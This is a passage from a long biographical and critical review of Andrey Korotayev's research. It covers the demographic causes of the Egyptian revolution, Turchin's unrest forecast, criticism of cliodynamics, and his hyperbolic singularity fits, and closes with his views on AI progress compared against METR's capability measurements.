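Korotayev and his colleagues had submitted the article before the Arab Spring and then added a postscript about it. In *Egyptian Revolution*, Korotayev and Zinkina checked each cause that journalists gave for President Mubarak's fall against the statistics.

Egypt's economy had grown about 4.5-fold in thirty years, and growth slowed only from 7.2 to 4.6 per cent during the world financial crisis. Unemployment was about 9 per cent, lower than in the United States or France. Fewer than 2 per cent of Egyptians lived on less than $1.25 a day, and about 20 per cent on less than $2, half the share that many news reports gave. Inequality was also modest by official measures, although household surveys tend to miss the richest people.

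The age structure was more unusual. Deaths per thousand people fell by nearly half between 1970 and 1990, and child mortality fell even faster. The yearly increase in population peaked in 1985–1989, so the largest generation was 21 to 25 years old in 2010. The number of Egyptians aged 20 to 24 had almost doubled in fifteen years. About half of the country's 2.5 million unemployed were in this age group, and more than 43 per cent of all the unemployed had university degrees. The number of young people without work had therefore doubled even though the unemployment rate was steady. Korotayev and Zinkina conclude that Mubarak's success in reducing child mortality in the 1980s contributed to his fall from power.

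Korotayev and Zinkina give food prices some weight. Egypt imports much of its food, and when world food prices soared in 2007–2008, the share of Egyptians living on less than $2 a day rose from 17.8 to 23 per cent, although the government kept the price of subsidized bread unchanged. The share fell to 19.5 per cent when food prices dropped in the crisis. Prices rose again in late 2010, and they estimate that this pushed more than three million people back below $2 a day within months. But they do not accept food prices as the main cause, because the same prices hurt the poor in Latin America and no wave of revolutions followed there.

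In a similar comparison, the timing of the youth bulge matches the uprisings poorly. In the 2011 postscript, the number of people aged 20 to 24 peaks around 2010 in Egypt, Tunisia and Syria, but not until about 2020 in Bahrain and about 2050 in Yemen, though both had large uprisings. In Libya it had peaked in 2005. Korotayev and his colleagues suggested that this might explain why events there were relatively mild, but Libya had a civil war in which its ruler was overthrown and killed.

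Their explanation for the low death toll in Egypt has not held up either. They thought educated protesters had made the 2011 revolution less bloody than the 1977 bread riots, and put the deaths at 300 in 2011 and 800 in 1977. An Egyptian inquiry later counted at least 846 deaths in the revolution, while most accounts of the 1977 riots give about 80 dead and hundreds injured.

In a 2013 study, Korotayev and his colleagues found that conflict within the elite and the government's ability to reduce social tensions predicted how much unrest each Arab country had in 2011 better than demography did. He still considered demography very important for explaining why unrest broke out across the region as a whole. That claim is more defensible but harder to test, because the region-wide unrest happened only once.

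In the 2011 forecast, most of North Africa, including Egypt, faced no significant risk of this kind between 2011 and 2050. But in *Forthcoming youth bulge in Egypt* (2024), Korotayev and Zinkina expect new youth bulges in Egypt and several neighbouring countries. Forecasts of the number of young adults are fairly reliable for twenty years, because those people have already been born, but beyond that they depend on guesses about future births.

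### Revolutions, Grinin and the HSE centre

Korotayev got the idea for a research unit at HSE University from the failure of existing theories to predict the Arab Spring. It began as the Laboratory for Monitoring the Risks of Socio-Political Destabilization and is now the Centre for Stability and Risk Analysis. The university's brochure *Center for Stability and Risk Analysis* (2023) dates the laboratory to 2013, while its *About the Centre* gives 2015. The centre's staff combine databases with field trips and focus particularly on what they call the Afrasian instability zone, which includes the Middle East and much of Africa.

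Korotayev also held a research post at the Russian Presidential Academy from 2012 to 2025 and taught global studies at Moscow State University. From 2008 to 2018 he helped coordinate an Academy of Sciences programme on modelling world dynamics. Another coordinator was the mathematician Askar Akayev, who had been president of Kyrgyzstan until a revolution removed him in 2005.

Korotayev's closest collaborator in this period has been Leonid Grinin, a Russian philosopher and historian. In 2011 they suggested that the Arab uprisings might be the start of a reorganization of the whole World System. They thought that parts of the system develop at different speeds, and that those that fall behind catch up in sudden bursts that affect many countries at once. With the American sociologist Jack Goldstone, they edited the *Handbook of Revolutions in the 21st Century* (2022). Grinin's *Modernization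 as a Factor of Revolutionary Destabilization in Historical Process* (2026) continues the argument about the escape from the Malthusian trap for present-day Africa and centres on industrialization. The article is theoretical and adds no new statistical test.

Grinin and Korotayev's *Great Divergence and Great Convergence* (2015) examines how western Europe and its offshoots became far richer than Asia, and how poorer countries have recently been catching up. Traditional accounts look for the causes of the divergence deep in European history, while historians of the "California school" argue that the richest parts of China kept up until about 1800. Grinin and Korotayev treat the divergence and convergence as two phases of one global modernization, and model both using education, population growth and regional productivity. If countries go through the same change at different times, the first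 to start will pull ahead, and the gap will narrow once the others are growing faster.

This explains why a gap could open and close, but not why Europe started first. Korotayev attributes Europe's early start partly to literacy. He and his colleagues argue that Protestantism helped capitalism less through the work ethic Max Weber described than by teaching people to read the Bible, and they find that countries with early mass literacy later grew faster. Richer places could also afford more schools, so the correlation leaves some doubt about whether literacy or wealth came first. In a comment quoted by HSE University, Goldstone praised the book for bridging the two schools, but he has co-edited with both men and is not an independent reviewer.

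### A forecast of unrest in the West

In 2010, Turchin predicted in *Nature* that the coming decade would probably bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe. He based the forecast on structural-demographic theory, which Goldstone developed to explain revolutions in early modern states. Turchin and Korotayev (2020) checked how the forecast had turned out in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*.

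The theory measures pressure for unrest by multiplying three quantities. Mass mobilization rises when wages fall behind GDP per head, and when more people are young or live in cities, as in the work on Egypt. Elite competition rises when too many people want positions of wealth and power. State distress is public debt as a share of GDP multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. Turchin and Korotayev calculate the elite's numbers and income from wages instead of measuring them directly, so mass mobilization and elite competition depend largely on the same wage data.

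To measure the outcome, they counted riots and anti-government demonstrations of at least about 100 people in an international database that ran to 2018. In both the United States and Britain, the yearly number of each had fallen to very low levels before rising about tenfold after 2010. France, Italy and Spain had similar increases. In the United States, peaceful demonstrations outnumbered riots five to one, whereas riots had been more common in the 1960s.

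Turchin predicted an increase in unrest when it was low and had been falling for decades. He was right about the direction, and the protests and riots of 2020 came after he and Korotayev had finished their main analysis. But he did not specify in his 2010 forecast how large the increase would be. Turchin published the details of the American model in 2013, and a team including Korotayev published the British one in 2017, but France, Italy and Spain had no model. Turchin and Korotayev checked their database against another source only up to 2010, so the evidence for the increase after that year comes from a single set of counts.

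One such success can support the theory only modestly. If unrest had an even chance of rising anyway, and the theory made a rise certain, the success would double the odds that the theory is right. The five countries hardly count as five separate successes, since they went through the same financial crisis and their protesters watched each other. Korotayev's research on the worldwide effects of the Arab Spring suggests that imitation could explain part of the increase, and the pressure index leaves out foreign influences.

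Turchin and Korotayev agree that such forecasts cannot be the main test, because they take a decade and modern countries are too closely connected. They put more weight on about twenty studies of past crises. But nearly all of these cover crises that occurred, and to judge how well the index works we also need to know how often pressure built up without causing one. One useful exception is a study of why Britain stayed stable after 1832.

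### Cliodynamics and its critics

Many historians doubt that events as different as a peasant revolt and a palace coup belong in one data series. Turchin and Korotayev's English index gives a year with a brief provincial rising the same score as a year of the Civil War. They call it crude but serviceable, and a crude measure can still reveal a strong pattern if its errors are unrelated to population. Historians also object that much depends on accidents, such as the killing of George Floyd in 2020. Turchin and Korotayev compare revolutions to earthquakes, because pressure builds slowly and predictably but nobody can foresee the trigger. The comparison is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless its users specify in advance how much pressure should lead to a revolution, and by what date.

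In *Rise of the war machines* (2021), Turchin, Hoyer and eleven co-authors, including Korotayev, used Seshat, a databank in which researchers code historical societies with the help of experts. They recorded whether 373 societies in 35 regions had each of 46 military technologies. World population, closeness to the Silk Routes, and the spread of iron and cavalry all predicted later improvements in military technology, while the size and sophistication of the state had no detectable effect. This fits Korotayev's view that inventions come from the whole connected world. But the data have only one value for world population in each century, the same for every region, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that was growing worldwide.

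Coding decisions alone can also produce a result. In 2019 a team of Seshat researchers that included Turchin, but not Korotayev, reported in *Nature* that belief in moralizing gods appeared after societies became complex. Critics showed that the result depended on counting such gods as absent when evidence was missing, and the team retracted the paper in 2021. Defenders of cliodynamics can reply that the critics found the error because the data were public, while a historian's private notes can seldom be checked this way. Turchin and Korotayev likewise published the data and code for their 2020 assessment.

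Korotayev co-edits several of the journals in which this debate takes place, including *Cliodynamics*, *Social Evolution & History* and the *Journal of Globalization Studies*, as well as the yearbook *History & Mathematics*. He does much of this editing with Grinin. The 2006 study of war appeared in *Social Evolution & History*, and "A Trap at the Escape from the Trap?" appeared in *Cliodynamics* and later, revised, in the yearbook. Editors often publish in their own journals, and the article on the trap was reviewed, but publication in a journal he edits is weaker evidence of outside approval than publication in *PLoS ONE*, which published the 2020 and 2021 papers, or the *Journal of North African Studies*, which published the new forecast for Egypt.

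## Big History, the singularity and artificial intelligence, 2007 to 2026

Korotayev also extended his work on hyperbolic population growth beyond human history. In 2007 he and the Russian biologist Alexander Markov published a study that used fossils to track the number of marine animal genera over the past 540 million years. A hyperbola fit the rise better than the exponential and logistic curves that biologists usually use. Hyperbolic growth requires a feedback beyond more genera producing more new genera, which alone would give an exponential curve. Markov and Korotayev suggested that greater diversity makes ecological communities more complex, which in turn helps diversity grow. Community structure therefore plays the same role in their explanation as technology does in the population model.

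However, fossils are a biased sample. Younger rocks are more plentiful and better preserved, so the number of known genera would rise towards the present even if the true number did not. In 2008 the palaeobiologist John Alroy and his colleagues corrected for this uneven sampling. They found that marine diversity in the past 23 million years was less than twice as high as in the middle of the Palaeozoic, about 400 million years ago, a rise small enough for many different curves to fit.

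Korotayev also has a post at the Eurasian Center for Big History and System Forecasting, part of the Institute of Oriental Studies. Óbuda University's *CV Andrej Korotayev* (2023) gives his rank at the institute as leading research professor. The centre's publications include *Teaching & Researching Big History* (2014), which he edited with Grinin, David Baker and Esther Quaedackers.

### Two lists of milestones

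In popular use, the singularity is the moment when technological progress, usually driven by artificial intelligence, becomes so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which dated it to 2045. His charts show the time between major events in the history of life and technology getting shorter. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned one of these charts into an equation.

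Kurzweil had taken the dates for this chart from Theodore Modis, a physicist in Geneva. Modis's 27 milestones run from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the human genome, and include the first flowers, stone tools and the printing press. Korotayev compared them with 20 "biospheric revolutions" listed by Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, who did not know of Modis's work. Panov's list runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991.

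Kurzweil plotted the time from each event to the next. Korotayev, following Panov, divides one by that time to get a rate in events per year. For example, Modis dates the Industrial Revolution to 1775 and the next milestone, which combines modern physics with radio, cars and aeroplanes, to 1900, so the rate is 1/125, or 0.008 events per year. Korotayev then plots each rate against the time left until the singularity and looks for the singularity date that gives the best fit. In the results, y is the rate and t is the year.

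| List | Events | Starts | Best equation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, used by Kurzweil | 27 | 10 billion years ago | y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 20 | 4 billion years ago | y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01 | 0.9991 |

Both exponents are so close to 1 that Korotayev drops them, leaving a simple hyperbola in which the rate doubles whenever the time left before the singularity halves. For 1775, the first equation gives 2.054/254, or 0.0081, almost exactly the rate in the list. An exponential curve fits far worse, with an R² of 0.28 in Korotayev (2025), an updated version of the paper in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*. Kurzweil had called the acceleration exponential and had not noticed that his own chart implied a singularity in 2029.

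### A slowdown instead of a takeoff

Taken literally, the equation for Modis's list gives about one milestone a century around 1830, one every eighteen months in 2026 and two a year in 2028. Korotayev does not expect milestones to keep accelerating this way. World population stopped following its own hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, decades before the singularity date. He puts the turning point for both population and world GDP at 1973, and cites studies that found innovation and economic growth slowing since then. He therefore interprets a singularity date of 2027 or 2029 as a sign that the long acceleration is ending and has probably ended already.

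LePoire (2023), a frequent co-author of Korotayev's who works at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, likewise writes that no real trend continues all the way to a singularity. Modis also expects a slowdown, although Kurzweil used Modis's list to predict the opposite.

They are surely right that nothing will become infinite. But a trend can break one year before its singularity or fifty years before, and the later it breaks, the higher the speed it reaches. Population growth, for example, broke from its trend early. Both lists of milestones end in the 1990s, so they cannot show whether the milestones did the same. Korotayev's case for a slowdown therefore depends on the studies of innovation and growth. The newest of these studies in the 2025 version are from 2020, and that version's conclusion is the same as in 2018.

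### The forecast for 2106

Korotayev gave other dates in a 2020 interview with IQ.HSE, HSE University's research site. He said that a singularity had already occurred in 2018 and that the world was now slowing down. He expected a new wave of acceleration to start around 2030 and have its own singularity in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years.

This forecast comes from his work with Grinin on production principles, their name for four long technological eras. The hunter-gatherer era lasted 30,000 years, the agrarian era 9,400 and the industrial era 525. The cybernetic era began in 1955 and should last 135 to 160 years. Grinin and Korotayev divide each era into six phases and hold that the relative lengths of the phases are the same in every era, so they can calculate the lengths of future phases from those of past ones. They expect self-regulating "smart" systems to emerge from about 2030 and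 to spread rapidly around the world from about 2055. Korotayev thinks medicine will lead this change because an ageing population will spend more on its health.

The dates differ because the methods use different data and describe different events. In the 2018 paper, Korotayev fits one curve to milestones from billions of years of life and technology, and the resulting date marks the end of the main acceleration. His work with Grinin starts around 40,000 BC and uses the lengths of eras and phases. The year 2106 falls near the expected end of the cybernetic era and belongs to a later, smaller wave, so it does not replace 2027 or 2029. But Korotayev has also placed the main turning point in 1973 and in 2018, and dates spread over several decades make it hard to say what would prove him wrong.

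The agrarian era was about a third as long as the era before it, and the industrial era was an eighteenth as long as the agrarian era. These ratios differ too much to predict the length of a fourth era, so the forecast date depends almost entirely on the assumption of six phases in fixed proportions.

### How much a good fit proves

Korotayev himself had serious doubts when he first saw the lists, and he still has many complaints about their choice of events and dates. Modis dates the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs to 54.6 million years ago, whereas Panov uses the accepted date of 66 million. Modis also counts the Second World War, the transistor, the structure of DNA and Sputnik as a single milestone, and counting them as four would change the rate.

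By the equation, the next milestones after Modis's last one in 1995 should fall in about 2012, 2020 and 2024. A supporter of Kurzweil might propose deep learning for 2012 and mRNA vaccines for 2020. A sceptic might reject both, and the method has no rule for settling the disagreement.

Korotayev began to take Modis's and Panov's lists seriously when he found that nearly the same equation fitted both. Modis had used Western works in English and Panov mostly Russian ones, and they had no sources in common. The origin of life is the only entry with roughly the same name and date in both lists. Neither man had tried to fit this equation.

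The agreement is less surprising once we look at the arithmetic. Suppose that one event happens x years before the singularity and the next happens rx years before it, where r is a fraction between 0 and 1. The interval is x − rx, so

rate × x = 1/(1 − r)

If each event comes halfway between the previous one and the singularity, r is 0.5 and the product is always 2, which gives a perfect hyperbola. In Modis's list r varies between about 0.25 and 0.66, but the product stays between 1.3 and 3 while x shrinks from ten billion years to 79. Deviations this small almost disappear on the logarithmic scales of Korotayev's regression. Even if every event fell at a random point between the previous one and the singularity, a list of this length would typically give an R² of about 0.98.

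Modis's list is more regular than a random one, and this regularity needs an explanation. It may reflect evolution itself, or it may result from how people choose events. Because we know and remember more about recent times, anyone who summarizes all of history on a page is likely to pick a few events from the last century, a few from the last thousand years and a few from the last million. Such a list has the same regular spacing whatever the true pace of change.

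Modis lists ten milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago and Panov lists seven, and few of them match. Korotayev takes this as evidence that the lists are independent. But if life on Earth had gone through one definite series of great transitions, two careful compilers should have found mostly the same ones. The differences make it more plausible that the compilers shared only a habit of selection, which would lead them to choose different events with similar spacing.

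Korotayev later came close to this objection himself. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) applied the method to the universe after the Big Bang, where the pace of change slows down, and obtained an R² of 0.999996. He concedes that this fit is too good. Each cosmic phase lasted so much longer than everything before it that the curve follows from the definition of the rate, whatever the data. The time from the Big Bang to the midpoint of such a phase is about half the phase's length, so the rate multiplied by that time must be about 0.5; the fitted constant is 0.549. An alternative test, based on the order of the events, gives an R² of 0.97 for ten events. The problem is milder for the lists about Earth, where an interval is about half of the remaining time instead of nearly all of it, but he presents those two fits much as before.

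The date is even less certain than the shape of the curve. Moving the singularity by several decades makes no difference to the fit of events that happened millions of years ago, so the date depends on a few intervals since the Renaissance. With Modis's dates, R² is 0.999 for a singularity in either 2029 or 2045, Kurzweil's year, and 0.998 for 2106. Panov used a different calculation on his own list and got 2004. The Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko got 1981 from another series of events. The American historian Henry Adams, writing in 1909, got 1921 by one calculation and 2025 by another.

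*The 21st Century Singularity and Global Futures* (2020), which Korotayev edited with LePoire, did not reach a consensus either. In a review titled *Fresh Look at the Global History*, Harper (2020) reports that Modis wrote in the book that forecasting a singularity is "pure speculation". The economist Graeme Snooks argued that the real trend is exponential, and Sergey Dobrolyubov's model put the singularity in the year 3930. Sergey Malkov found that biological and social growth share a type of acceleration but not a singularity. In the closing chapter, Korotayev answered the objection that the pattern comes from human perception. Harper thinks Korotayev clearly showed that the pattern is real, though this admiring review appeared in a journal that Korotayev co-edits.

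His best reply is the comparison with population, because nobody chooses which people to count. Von Foerster's equation has the same form and almost the same date, although Korotayev warns against taking the match of dates too seriously. He also cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that the human population grew about 2.5 to 2.8 times between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, while the intervals shrank by a similar factor. If α is that factor and n is the number of revolutions so far, then population is

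N = kα^n

where k is a constant. Combining this with von Foerster's hyperbola gives

dn/dt = 1/[(2027 − t) ln α]

so the rate of revolutions follows a hyperbola too. Korotayev concludes that the two curves describe one process. But if population follows a hyperbola, it will grow by the same factor between the events of any list whose remaining times shrink by that factor. Fomin's result would therefore appear even if the spacing came from the compiler's habits. Nor can the number of people explain an acceleration that supposedly began billions of years before there were any.

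### Views on artificial intelligence

Korotayev has written much more about the singularity than about AI. In the interview with IQ.HSE, he rejected the idea that progress would accelerate beyond human control and be controlled by AI. He said that experts expected breakthroughs in only two or three of twelve fields of AI, with growth slowing in the others. He thought this fitted a general decline, in which truly important patents had become rarer since the 1950s and 1960s and fundamental physics had passed its peak in the 1920s and 1930s. He also argued that the number of possible discoveries is limited because the universe contains a limited amount of matter. This argument is weak because a limited set of elements can be combined in a vast number of ways, as the 26 letters of the alphabet are in books.

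His later statements are more open. *The Singularity in Big History*, by Korotayev and LePoire, mentions that the difficulty of developing AI might end the long acceleration. It also describes a continuing debate over whether change will speed up, slow down, level off or collapse at the singularity. Their more recent joint work covers cosmic history rather than AI. *Complexity Growth Patterns in the Stelliferous Era of Big History* (2025) discusses how successive generations of stars built up the chemical elements needed for planets and life, and a chapter published in 2026 continues with the same era.

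Korotayev also discussed AI and the singularity in an interview with the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. HSE University's *Professor Andrey Korotaev on Gen Z protests, demography, technological challenges* summarizes the interview in five points, most of them about protests and about conflicts in Africa and the Middle East. In the point most relevant here, Korotayev says that humanity is in a unique stage of development and that history has no answers to some of its present problems, though he makes his own forecasts by extending historical trends.

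Progress in AI since 2020 has been much faster than his remarks suggested. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. These are largely software tasks, and Korotayev did not name his twelve fields, so the figures cannot strictly refute his estimate. But METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so a slowdown in most of AI looks like a poor forecast.

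The pace of technology as a whole depends on many fields, so it can fall even when one of them speeds up. If twelve fields count equally, and one doubles its speed while the other eleven slow down by a tenth, the overall pace falls slightly. New methods also take time to spread, and models that write software well have not yet made transport or energy cheaper.

AI could still undermine Korotayev's reasoning in a way that a boom in, say, aviation could not. He ties technology to population because more people means more inventors, and he expects both to slow down together. If AI systems can do the work of inventors, the number of inventors can keep growing after population growth has stopped. The effect would then depend on how much AI speeds up research outside computing, which METR's software tasks do not measure directly. Korotayev's 2020 forecast offers a broader test, since he expects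 the boom of the 2030s to raise world economic growth, but not to the level of the 2000s, let alone that of the mid-twentieth century.
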